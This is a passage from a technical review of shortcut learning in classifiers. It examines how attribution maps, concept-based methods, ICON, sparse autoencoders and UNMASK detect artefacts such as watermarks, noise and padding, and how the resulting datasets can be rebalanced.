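The total relevance stays roughly constant from layer to layer, and the map shows the share that reaches each pixel. A watermark that contributes much of the score should therefore receive much of the relevance.

Masking methods hide parts of the input and measure how the model's score changes. The simplest covers one region at a time, and the score should fall sharply when that region contains the watermark. LIME covers many random combinations of regions and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. SHAP approximates the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages how much a region adds to the score when combined with different sets of other regions. All of these methods can go wrong because a partly covered picture is unlike anything in the training data. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that the score may then change because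 the input is unfamiliar, even if the covered part was irrelevant.

### Noise over the whole picture

Faint noise is much harder to see in an attribution map than a watermark is. Suppose a bird classifier's score for a picture of 50,176 pixels rises by 10 because of noise across the whole picture and by 1 because of the bird's beak, which covers 500 pixels. A method that divides the score among the pixels gives every pixel about 0.0002 for the noise and each beak pixel another 0.002. The map then shows a beak on an even background, although the noise contributed ten times as much as the beak.

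Random noise is as often negative as positive, so a network can't detect it by adding up pixels. It has to compute something like the sum of squared differences between neighbours, Σ (x_i − x_{i+1})². The gradient at each pixel then depends on how that pixel happens to differ from its neighbours, so the map looks like random speckle. Plain gradient maps often look like this even when the model doesn't rely on noise. In a perfectly smooth picture, the gradient is zero everywhere, even if the model classifies the picture by its lack of noise.

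The other methods also have difficulty revealing an artefact that is spread across the image. The noise that SmoothGrad adds to the input can mask the artefact. Grad-CAM would probably produce a diffuse map, and integrated gradients and LRP would divide the score into tiny shares. Covering one region changes the score little if the noise in the remaining regions still reveals the class, much as most parts of an NIH X-ray revealed the hospital.

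### Comparing an affected model with a clean one

Müller and colleagues also tested whether four of these methods could expose shortcuts based on dust, hue, lens and sensor artefacts. They compared the maps of a baseline model trained on clean images with those of a model trained with one artefact, using the same test images for both. They summed the squared differences between the maps, took the square root and divided by the number of images. As a control, they compared the baseline with a second model trained on clean images. The figures in the table are comparable only within a row.

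| Method | Second clean model | Dust | Hue | Lens | Sensor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad | 7.5 ± 2.3 | 9.1 ± 2.4 | 8.4 ± 2.4 | 8.1 ± 2.3 | 15.9 ± 1.9 |
| Gradient saliency | 9.7 ± 2.5 | 11.7 ± 2.7 | 10.8 ± 2.7 | 10.5 ± 2.6 | 11.2 ± 2.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 24.8 ± 7.8 | 24.4 ± 7.8 | 24.9 ± 7.8 | 25.0 ± 7.7 | 40.2 ± 9.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.7 ± 0.4 | 1.5 ± 0.5 | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 2.6 ± 0.3 |

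The paper's abstract calls even simple shortcuts "difficult to detect" with attribution methods, but the paper concludes that these methods can indicate shortcuts. The table supports both statements, for different artefacts. With SmoothGrad, the difference rose from 7.5 for the control, a pair of clean models, to 15.9 with the sensor pattern, which also stood out with integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. The hue and lens artefacts stayed close to the control with every method. The table's caption says the figures come from the COVID X-rays, but the main text says they combine all the datasets. If the caption is right, the maps did not reveal two artefacts that had reduced accuracy to the level of guessing.

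The sensor pattern covers the whole picture, but it is fixed and shows up in the example maps as a kind of checkerboard, which helps explain why it was detected. Noise that differs from picture to picture may not leave such a visible trace.

An auditor could rarely compare a suspect model's maps with those of a clean model, because that requires a model trained for the same task on data without the artefact. Anyone with enough clean data to train one could also test the suspect model on that data, and a drop in accuracy would be much clearer evidence than a difference between maps. The difference also doesn't show what the artefact is, so someone still has to look at the maps and recognise it.

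### Benchmarks with a known answer

To judge whether a map is correct, researchers need to know what the model relies on. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, controlled this by assigning random labels to photographs of two similar bird species. They then added an artefact (a watermark, blur, pixel noise, or a change in brightness or hue) to part of every picture labelled positive. The birds no longer predicted the label, so a network could do much better than chance only by using the artefact.

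Of 100 networks, 70 were more than 95% accurate. A correct map for these networks should place nearly all its attribution in the area of the artefact. None of the five methods tested (gradient saliency, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) did this consistently. SHAP was the best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in the artefact's area when that area covered 40% of the picture, compared with the 40% expected from a random map.

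The maps often marked a watermark that was present better than the place where one was missing, although a missing watermark was the only basis for a negative decision. SHAP marked large watermarks better than small ones, which is unhelpful because people most need help with artefacts they can't easily see.

Zhou and colleagues also tested networks that could use both the bird and the artefact. If 80% of the labels remain correct, the artefact alone raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, a gain of 50 points. Adding the artefact to the bird raises accuracy from at most 80% to 100%, a gain of at least 20 points. The artefact's Shapley value is the average of these two gains, at least 35 points out of a total gain of 50, so it should get at least 70% of the attribution. This minimum should fall as more labels remain correct. SHAP's attribution fell in this way for watermarks but not for the other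 artefacts, even though SHAP is supposed to approximate Shapley values.

In one test, researchers gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A network trained on these reviews reached more than 97% accuracy, so it must have used the articles. The network's attention weights set how much each word counts in its summary of a text, and some researchers treat such weights as an attribution map. The articles received 8.6% of the attention, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

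Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before any audit, developers train a model that is certain to use a known artefact and check that their chosen attribution method marks it. If the method fails this test, there is good reason not to trust a map of the real model that shows nothing unusual. Passing is less informative, because the method may still miss other kinds of artefact.

### Why a map can mark something unrelated to the class

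In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) compared sixteen attribution methods on small artificial pictures in which shapes made of four blocks determined the class. The background was white noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Their baselines were random values, the picture itself and two edge detectors, none of which involves the trained model.

No attribution method was best throughout, and popular ones often failed to beat the baselines. When the shapes could appear anywhere, in any of four orientations, on smoothed noise, a simple edge detector beat nearly all the methods. The researchers warn that the shapes were unusually prominent in this version, which probably favoured the edge detector. Networks with different designs also produced very different maps despite solving the same task well.

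Most attribution methods did worse on smoothed noise than on white noise. The researchers attribute this to suppressor variables, which are unrelated to the class but help a model remove unwanted variation from other features. Suppose the class is y = 1 or y = −1 and the background brightness e varies at random. One pixel shows both, p = y + e, and its neighbour shows only the background, q = e. The best rule is p − q, which equals y. Its gradient is 1 for p and −1 for q, so a map of absolute gradients marks both pixels equally, even though q by itself is unrelated to the class. Smoothing creates such pairs because it makes neighbouring pixels similar.

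Whether the mark on q is an error depends on what the map is for. The map describes the model correctly, since the model uses q and changing q would change the score. The benchmark counts the mark as a false positive because, under its definition, a feature is important only if it is associated with the class. This stricter definition matters in a search for shortcuts, because an auditor who sees a mark on the background may conclude that the background predicts the class when the model is only correcting for the lighting.

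Marks may also be misleading because some methods respond mainly to the picture. *AttributionLab* cites earlier evidence that certain methods produce the same map after the network's learned parameters are replaced with random ones. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation using photographs of cats and dogs, some with a translucent watermark. One training set had the watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, another had it on half of each class, and a third had no watermark.

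The network trained on the first set had an AUC of 0.92 on matched test data, 0.86 on clean pictures and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. It therefore relied partly on the watermark. The network trained on the balanced set had an AUC of about 0.89 on all three tests.

Clark and colleagues then divided the average attribution in the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. The ratio was around 2 with the watermark present, regardless of the network's training set, and around 1 without it. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had predicted the class in training explained only 2% to 3%. Networks trained only on pictures without watermarks gave the watermark the highest attribution.

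Inverting the brightness code, so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white, did not change the pictures. But with this code, one version of LRP and a variant of SHAP gave the watermarked area less attribution than the same area without a watermark. Both methods were apparently responding to the size of the pixel values. This fits the formula for integrated gradients, which multiplies by each pixel's distance from the baseline when calculating its attribution.

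The researchers repeated the experiment with an artefact that affected the whole picture, darkening many animal pictures and lightening many vehicle pictures. The network's AUC fell from 0.97 on matched data to 0.64 when lightness was unrelated to the class. Most methods gave lightness more attribution in lighter test pictures and less in darker ones, whether or not the network had learned the shortcut.

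These results cast doubt on the best-known success of attribution maps. In 2019, researchers used LRP to produce maps that highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses, and the watermark was indeed unevenly distributed between the classes. Clark and colleagues used the same LRP settings and found that the maps highlight a watermark in any case. The horse classifier may well have relied on the watermark, but the map alone is weak evidence that it did.

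Clark and colleagues used absolute attribution values, which don't show whether a pixel counts for or against a class. The watermark should consistently push the score towards "dog" after biased training, but have no consistent direction after balanced training. A map that kept the signs might therefore distinguish the two networks better.

### Artefacts that the auditor doesn't know about

An auditor usually has no list of artefacts, and may not have a picture containing the one the model relies on. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. They counted a model as affected if adding the artefact to pictures of other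 classes made the model assign more than 85% of them to that class, and as normal if each artefact had this effect on fewer than 10%.

The maps were compared using a similarity index that is 1 for identical pictures and near 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives figures for the hand X-rays, and its "ideal map" marks only the tag. Guided backpropagation is a variant of gradient saliency that passes back only positive signals.

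| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Affected model and ideal map, tag present | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model and ideal map, tag present | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Affected and normal model, tag present | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Affected and normal model, no tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

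The first row shows that the methods mark a known tag fairly well. But the scores in the second row are not much lower, so an auditor could easily suspect a model that ignores the tag. With the blurred background, all the methods performed poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the last row that maps of pictures without the tag don't reveal the shortcut. The numbers support this less well than the paper suggests. By the paper's own rule of thumb, values between 0.2 and 0.4 mean weak similarity, so with three of the four methods the affected model's maps did look different. The paper also gives no figure for two normal models, which would be a control like the one Müller and colleagues used. The conclusion is still plausible, because a map can't mark a tag that isn't in the picture.

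The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw SmoothGrad maps, and others saw influential training pictures or a concept explanation, which measures how much a property such as "stripes" affects the output. A control group saw only predictions.

The control group's median rating of the affected model was 4, whether or not they knew about possible artefacts. Among participants who didn't know, the median was 3 with each kind of explanation, so the explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Among those who did know, only the group with concept explanations rejected it, with a median of 2. The median for SmoothGrad stayed at 3.

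### The reply

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that maps can contain information about a shortcut even if people can't see it. They also criticised the similarity index because maps of pure noise scored almost as well on it as ideal ones in their test (0.965 and 1.000). Adebayo and colleagues report an index near zero for two random pictures, so this criticism may depend on how the maps were prepared.

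For each artefact, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 affected and 100 clean networks to recognise simple shapes. They made attribution maps with integrated gradients and trained a separate classifier to tell from a single map whether it came from an affected network. They tested this classifier on maps from networks it had not trained on. The table shows its percentage accuracy on two collections of artificial pictures, where chance is 50%. "Unaffected pictures" have no artefact and belong to classes that never had it in training.

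| Artefact | dSprites, all pictures | dSprites, unaffected pictures | 3dshapes, all pictures | 3dshapes, unaffected pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square in a corner | 79.9 | 59.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Vertical stripe | 83.1 | 68.9 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| Noise on every pixel | 71.7 | 61.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |

In 3dshapes, the maps for unaffected pictures showed nothing a person could use. Even noise on every pixel left a recognisable trace there, although it was harder to detect than the square or the stripe in dSprites.

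But this reply doesn't solve the auditor's problem. The classifier learned from the maps of 70 networks with the artefact and 70 without it, and anyone who can produce those networks already knows the artefact. A better test would be to train the classifier on maps from networks that rely on squares or stripes, then see whether it recognises networks that rely on noise. Until someone shows that it can, the experiment supports the narrower claim that people miss information in the maps.

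### From the decision back to the training pictures

An ordinary attribution map covers only the image the model is classifying, so it can't mark an artefact whose absence caused an error. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) maps the training images instead. Its method first looks for training images that influenced a particular decision, then for the parts of those images that mattered.

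For a training picture and a test picture, let g_train and g_test be the gradients of the model's loss with respect to its parameters. The influence score is the cosine of the angle between them:

S = (g_train · g_test) / (|g_train| × |g_test|)

If S is close to 1, a small training step that reduces the error on one picture also reduces it on the other. If S is negative, the same step increases the error on the other picture. To make the map, the researchers take the derivative of S with respect to each pixel of the training picture and smooth the result with SmoothGrad.

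The maps were tested on 1,000 pairs of small pictures, each with one training picture and one test picture. For each pair, the network was trained for one more step on the training picture with only some of its pixels kept. Keeping the 20% of pixels that the map marked most strongly lowered the average loss on the test picture by 0.078, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The marked pixels therefore had more influence on the test picture than randomly chosen ones.

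To test the method on a shortcut, Bacha and George put a red square in the corner of training pictures of sheep but not of cows. The test pictures had no square, and the network often mistook sheep for cows. For one such error, Grad-CAM marked mainly the sheep, which did not help explain the mistake. With the new method, the most influential training pictures were of sheep with the red square, and the map marked the square. When the researchers put the square in a larger share of the pictures, accuracy on sheep fell and the square received more attribution.

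A red square is also a conspicuous object, so the result needs a control like the one in the watermark experiment. If the square appeared equally often on cows and sheep, it should receive little attribution. The method also requires the training pictures and the model's parameters, which an outside auditor of a commercial detector usually can't get. Because the method still assigns attribution pixel by pixel, faint noise over a whole training picture would probably be as hard to recognise as in an ordinary map.

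## Can explanations name an artefact that nobody suspected?

An attribution map can show at most that one decision depended on one part of one input, such as the lower left corner of a photograph. An auditor also needs to know what is in that corner and whether the model relies on it throughout the class. Several methods therefore combine many explanations into a statement about a whole class, preferably in words.

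### Sorting maps into groups

In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues studied two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object. One was a pre-trained neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older statistical summary of image patches. Both recognised horses very well on the test set.

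Maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation showed that the neural network and the Fisher vector classifier recognised horse pictures differently. The neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's maps mostly highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a photographer's watermark naming their source. People had used the benchmark for years without noticing that these watermarks were distinctive of horse pictures.

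Clark and colleagues later showed that the maps alone are weak evidence, but Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the pictures. Cutting out the watermark greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but barely changed the neural network's. Pasting the watermark onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

The researchers first found the watermark by reading maps one at a time, which is too slow for a large dataset. They automated this with spectral relevance analysis, which computes a map for every picture in a class, shrinks the maps to one size and groups similar ones by spectral clustering. The clustering step stores the similarity of each pair of maps in a matrix, derives a second matrix from it and examines the second matrix's eigenvalues. If the maps formed four groups with nothing in common, exactly four eigenvalues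 would be zero. Real groups overlap a little, so the four smallest eigenvalues are only close to zero, and a jump before the fifth suggests four groups. A person then looks at a few groups instead of thousands of maps.

The analysis found four groups of maps for the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures. The maps highlighted a horse and rider in one group and hurdles or other riding equipment in another. The other two groups highlighted the watermark, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones, probably because its position differs between the two shapes. The clustering compares maps place by place, so it should work best for artefacts in a fixed position. Maps of an artefact whose position varies would have little in common, and noise over the whole picture would at best produce a group of featureless maps.

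The analysis also exposed an artefact that the researchers had missed when they read the neural network's maps for all 20 classes. The network accepts only square pictures, so the software padded the borders of any that weren't square. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and one group of maps highlighted it. Changing the padding strongly changed the network's output. This is good evidence that clustering can reveal an unsuspected artefact, although a person still had to recognise what the maps had in common.

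### Concept activation vectors

An auditor can also name a property and measure how much a class depends on it, instead of looking for a pattern in the maps. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) does this with concept activation vectors. To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, the auditor collects striped pictures (about 30 can be enough) and a set of random ones. The auditor then runs both sets through the network and trains a linear classifier to separate them by the activity in one layer. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped pictures.

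Let f(x) be the layer's activity for picture x, and let h be the function that computes the zebra score from this activity. The sensitivity of the score to stripes is then

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

A positive value means a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The class-wide result is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. It counts only signs, so a concept that raises every score by a tiny amount gets the maximum of 1. Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. They keep a concept only if its results differ consistently from 0.5.

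The vector may also represent something other than the intended concept. When Kim and colleagues built a vector from pictures labelled "CEO" and used it to rank pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, apparently because the vector represented clothing. The larger limitation for finding unknown artefacts is that somebody has to think of the concept and collect examples of it.

### Putting sounds into words

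Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, dispense with the list of concepts by having other models describe what a classifier responds to. Their method needs only the classifier's outputs and has five steps:

1. Software divides a recording into segments of 100 milliseconds and silences many different combinations of them. A random forest, a standard statistical learner, predicts the classifier's output from which segments were silenced, and this gives each segment an importance.
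2. The software keeps the most important tenth of the recording and replaces the rest with zeros.
3. Six audio-language models, which accept sound and produce text, each describe what remains.
4. For each of the six, a language model reads the descriptions of 30 recordings per class and condenses them into five concepts per class. It merges synonyms and keeps only concepts that recur within the class and are absent from the others.
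5. The same language model compares the six lists, and a concept survives if it appears on at least three of them.

To test the method, Bolaños and colleagues used recordings from AudioSet Strong, whose labels give the times of each sound. They chose five classes and paired each with a sound that often accompanies it, such as applause with laughter. For applause, they made two versions of the data, one in which every applause recording contained laughter and one in which none did. The recordings of the other four classes contained no laughter and were the same in both versions. Each class had 500 recordings, 50 of them for testing.

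The table gives balanced accuracy for the class in question, for which 0.5 is chance. "With" and "without" refer to the accompanying sound.

| Class and accompanying sound | Trained with, tested with | Trained with, tested without | Trained without, tested with | Trained without, tested without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | 0.801 | 0.899 |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.821 | 0.856 |
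| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | 0.845 | 0.762 |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | 0.813 | 0.807 |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | 0.829 | 0.829 |

Bolaños and colleagues count a shortcut as learned if the classifier trained with the sound does significantly worse without it. By this criterion, four of the five classifiers learned the shortcut, and the dog classifier did not.

The applause recordings with and without laughter are different recordings, and one set may be easier, which weakens the comparison. The classifiers trained without the sound indicate the size of this difference. For birds, the classifier trained without wind still scored 0.083 higher on the windy recordings, so about half of the 0.176 drop in the wind row may not come from a shortcut. This makes wind the weakest of the four cases. For applause, the recordings with laughter were harder for a classifier that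 had not trained on them, so the drop of 0.075 probably understates the shortcut.

The next table lists the concepts that survived for each class, with the number of audio-language models that produced them.

| Class and accompanying sound | Classifier trained without the sound | Classifier trained with the sound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applause, laughter | Beep (4), applause (3), crowd noise (3), explosion (3) | Laughter (5), applause (4) |
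| Dog, clock | Dog barking (6), animal sounds (3) | Dog barking (6), sneezing (4), grunting (4), whimpering (4) |
| Bird, wind | Bird chirping (6) | Bird chirping (4), continuous sound (3) |
| Car, male speech | Car engine (4), vehicle horn (3) | Male speech (5), car engine (4) |
| Liquid, female speech | Water flowing (5) | Speaking (4), water splashing (3) |

The method clearly exposed three of the four learned shortcuts. Laughter and speech appeared only where the classifier had trained with them, and no clock appeared for the dog classifier, which had not learned to use it. Wind appeared only as "continuous sound". Only one of the six models, Audio Flamingo Next, produced "wind", so the vote removed the correct word.

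Bolaños and colleagues could report no false alarms only because they knew which sound to look for. An auditor without that knowledge would see "beep" as the best-supported concept for the applause classifier trained without laughter. Half of the 30 applause recordings had music-related labels, and they think the audio-language models described abruptly cut music as beeps. They attribute "explosion" to a misdescription of applause. It got three votes, as many as "continuous sound", so the number of votes doesn't separate a vague but correct clue from a mistake. To tell them apart, the auditor has to listen to the recordings, or remove the sound and test the classifier again.

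### Artefacts without an ordinary name

All the accompanying sounds in this experiment were audible events with everyday names. The artefacts in speech benchmarks often aren't, and the method may well miss them.

White noise runs through every segment of a recording, so silencing a few segments would change little, and none would seem especially important. The tenth that the software keeps would contain noisy speech, which an audio-language model might simply describe as "a person speaking". Human and synthetic recordings would then get the same description, which would be discarded because a concept must be unique to its class.

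An explanation method that silences segments might miss the length of the silence before the first word. Silencing a segment that is already silent changes almost nothing, while silencing the first word lengthens the pause. The method might therefore assign importance to the first word, and the resulting description would be about speech. Replacing segments with noise might help, but Bolaños and colleagues present their main results for replacement with zeros.

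They expect the method to detect subtler shortcuts as audio-language models improve. Better models would probably have named the wind. But they would not help when the wrong segment reaches the model, or when the cue is a compression trace or a watermark that people can't hear. A direct test would be to run the method on speech detectors that Sahidullah and colleagues trained with noise in one class, since those detectors certainly rely on an artefact.

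### Encoded or used?

Concept methods can also report an artefact that a layer encodes but the model doesn't use, such as the microscope used to take a skin photograph. The problem is worse when the microscope correlates with the diagnosis in the audit data, because a classifier can then partly infer one from the other. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) address this in *ICON decomposition* by judging all the concepts together.

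ICON needs a set of examples annotated for every concept and for the correct label. It calculates what share of the variation in a layer's activity each of these variables explains, and what share remains unexplained. The shares add up to 1, so they can be compared between layers. The label stands in for genuine signs of disease, which nobody has annotated.

The calculation uses partial least squares, which finds the combination of variables that varies most closely with some combination of the layer's units. It then removes that combination of variables and repeats the search on the remainder. Within each combination, the variables enter a regression one at a time, starting with the most heavily weighted. Each variable gets credit only for the variation that the earlier ones left unexplained.

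Suppose a unit's activity equals the diagnosis y, and the microscope c correlates at 0.9 with the diagnosis in the audit data. By itself, the microscope explains 0.9² = 81% of the unit's variation, although the model doesn't use it. ICON enters the diagnosis first, and since the diagnosis explains all of the variation, 0% is left for the microscope.

The same rule can hide a shortcut. Suppose the activity is 0.55y + 0.45c, where y is the diagnosis and c is the microscope, both on the same scale and again with a correlation of 0.9. The diagnosis again enters first and gets 96% of the credit. The microscope gets only 4%, although it has almost half the weight. At a correlation of 0.3, it would get 28%. The audit data should therefore contain the artefact without a strong link to the label, even if the training data had one.

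Rane and colleagues tested ICON on ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin photographs, after removing the 795 that showed a real microscope lens. They inserted an artificial lens artefact into 0% to 90% of the melanoma pictures, in steps of 10%, and trained a VGG-16 network on each version. They then audited all ten networks on the same pictures, with the artefact in 10% of the melanomas and a correlation of 0.30.

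The artefact's share of the total importance assigned to the listed concepts and diagnoses rose from about 0% to 43% in the network's output. Actual reliance on the artefact also rose, but was modest. Removing it from the test pictures lowered balanced accuracy by 0.2 percentage points for the network trained at 10% and by 7.0 points for the network trained at 90%.

Comparing layers shows whether a network uses an artefact or only encodes it. The early layers encoded the artefact both in the network trained without it and in the one trained at 40%. It disappeared from the last few layers of the first network, but in the second it kept a large share through to the output.

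ICON also produced fewer false alarms than the alternatives. Rane and colleagues audited the clean network on data in which the correlation between artefact and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON assigned the artefact less than 1% in the last two layers. A linear probe, which predicts the artefact from a layer's activity much as Souza and colleagues predicted the scanner, assigned it up to 12%. Concept activation vectors also gave high scores, which changed erratically.

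On simulated pictures with known answers, the method misplaced about a third of the importance in one internal layer and a fifth in the next. The best alternatives misplaced half and two fifths, respectively.

ICON was also useful on real brain scans with nothing planted in them. A network distinguished middle-aged and older binge drinkers from people who never binge with 60.0% accuracy, and ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex. When Rane and colleagues retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to chance.

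But sex was one of 30 concepts on a list that people had drawn up. An artefact missing from the list would show up only as a large unexplained share, which is hard to interpret. In a second network, which estimated people's age from brain scans, 22% of the variation in the output remained unexplained. Actual age explained about 77%, so the unexplained share was roughly the size of the network's ordinary prediction error. An unlisted artefact could have contributed to it, but so could that error or a concept encoded nonlinearly.

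### Looking for single units

A sparse autoencoder can also separate an artefact from the rest of a layer's activity. A unit in an ordinary network often responds to several unrelated things, such as a lesion and a plaster. The autoencoder is a small second network that converts the layer's activity into a larger set of units and reconstructs the original activity from them. A penalty keeps most of the new units near zero for any one picture, which makes each more likely to represent one thing.

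In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) applied this method to skin photographs in which half of the benign lesions but only 0.5% of the malignant ones appeared with coloured bandages. They correlated each new unit's activity with the presence of a bandage, set the most strongly correlated 1% of units to zero and passed the reconstructed activity to the unchanged final layer. With 25 annotated pictures for each combination of diagnosis and bandage, a ResNet50 network's accuracy on malignant lesions with bandages rose from 33.5% to 74.9%. AlexNet's accuracy rose only from 38.6% to 52.8%.

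The large gain for ResNet50 is good evidence that the muted units affected its decisions. But Ahsan and colleagues had to know about the bandages to find those units. An auditor could instead look at the pictures that activate each unit most strongly and try to recognise an artefact. This would require no annotations, but Ahsan and colleagues did not test it. If a unit responds to faint noise, the pictures that activate it would seem to have nothing in common.

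### Candidates written as code

A program can check for a pattern even if the pattern has no ordinary name. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) applies this idea to text classifiers. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. UNMASK then repairs faulty code, merges duplicates, runs every pattern on 5,000 labelled examples, and keeps those associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.

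To test whether the classifier uses such a pattern, Ravuru and Srivastava first check whether it tends to choose the label associated with the pattern even in examples where that label is wrong. If it does, a language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. The pattern counts as used if the classifier's probability for the associated label falls far enough.

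They tried this on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a classifier decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The statistical stage selected ten patterns, including heavy word overlap and negation in the second sentence. The edits confirmed nine of them for the language model BERT and six for its successor RoBERTa. In the data, the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", but the edits did not confirm this pattern for either model.

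For sentiment, the edits confirmed none of the 13 word patterns tested. This makes sense, because a sentiment classifier should respond to words such as "terrible", and a rewrite that keeps the review negative has to express the same opinion in another way.

The count of nine may be too high, because the rewrite removed all the patterns in a text together, and three of the ten patterns were versions of word overlap. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the effect measured for each pattern is an upper limit, and that a rewrite can change other properties of the text.

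MNLI is also a weak test of whether the method can find something nobody suspected. Researchers described its word-overlap and negation patterns years ago, and the language model that proposed these patterns may have been trained on their papers. A collection of online comments labelled for toxicity gives somewhat better evidence. Six of the ten patterns found there contained words for demographic groups. Together they covered six of the eight groups that people had annotated, although the method had no access to those annotations. The ten single words with the strongest statistical association were all insults. Still, the link between group names and toxicity labels was also well known.

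Some shortcuts can't be written as a line of code. Ravuru and Srivastava give topic and style as examples, and style would include the publishers' house styles that Verma's news classifier seems to have learned. Measurable artefacts are more promising, because a similar method for sound or images could propose short programs that calculate the share of silence, the sum of a JPEG quantisation table or the energy above a certain frequency. Such a program could identify a trace that audio-language models have no word for, as long as the model writing the programs proposed one that measures it.

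### What an auditor has to supply

| Method | Preparation | Access to the model | Source of the artefact's name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spectral relevance analysis | Pictures of a class | Internal connections | A person looking at the groups |
| Concept activation vectors | Example pictures for each concept | Internal activity and gradients | A list drawn up in advance |
| Audio concept method | Recordings of each class | Outputs only | Audio-language models, with a person to check |
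| ICON | A few hundred examples annotated for every concept | Internal activity | A list drawn up in advance |
| Sparse autoencoder | 50 to 100 pictures annotated for the artefact | Internal activity and the final layer | The annotations |
| UNMASK | Labelled texts | Output probabilities | A language model, as code |

An outside auditor of a commercial detector usually has only its outputs, which are not enough for four of the six methods. The auditor can still use the audio concept method or UNMASK, but both also need representative data, and UNMASK needs the detector's probabilities. With full access, spectral relevance analysis has the best record on unsuspected artefacts, because it found the blue borders around the aeroplanes, which nobody had planted or predicted. ICON is more useful once there is a list of suspected artefacts, since it can narrow 30 concepts down to the one or two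 worth testing by intervention.

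## What removes such a shortcut, and how can one tell that it is gone?

Once an auditor has identified an artefact, developers can change the data so that the artefact no longer predicts the class, or change the training so that the model uses it less. Changing the data is usually better, because when the artefact is the best predictor of the labels, the model fits the training data better by using it, and a training method has to counteract that.

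### Making the classes alike

Developers can prevent most artefacts by recording both classes with the same equipment, in mixed order, and processing every file the same way. If the recordings already exist, they can only remove the artefact or add it to the files that lack it.

Deleting an artefact often leaves part of it behind. In trimmed speech recordings, for example, some of the silence remained because of a click before the first word. The edit can also become a new artefact. If software paints over the metal token on one hospital's X-rays, only that hospital's images have a painted patch. To avoid this, developers have to paint over the same area in every image.

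Adding the artefact to both classes at the same rate doesn't make it equally common if one class already had more of it. Suppose 95% of positive recordings and 5% of negative ones contain noise, and developers add similar noise to a random half of all recordings. Noise is now in 97.5% of positives and 52.5% of negatives, and a model that calls every noisy recording positive is still right 72.5% of the time. To bring both shares to 95%, the developers would have to leave the positives alone and add noise to about 95% of the negatives that lack it. The model must also be unable to distinguish the added noise from the original.

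### Matched pairs of real and generated images

Matching the compression and size of the files improved detectors trained on GenImage, but real and generated images also differ in what they depict. In *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024) address this difference by making each generated image from a photograph. Their method, B-Free, conditions Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the photograph, so that the output shows the same scene with the generator's traces in it. They made 309,102 images this way from 51,517 photographs, including inpainted versions in which the model replaced an object or the background.

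The table compares detectors trained on different kinds of generated image. The figures are averages over seven generators and three social networks.

| Generated images in training | AUC | Balanced accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Made from text descriptions of the photographs | 0.935 | 61.9 |
| Photographs passed through an autoencoder | 0.946 | 80.7 |
| B-Free without inpainting | 0.947 | 81.4 |
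| B-Free with inpainting (three versions) | 0.980–0.993 | 92.2–96.4 |

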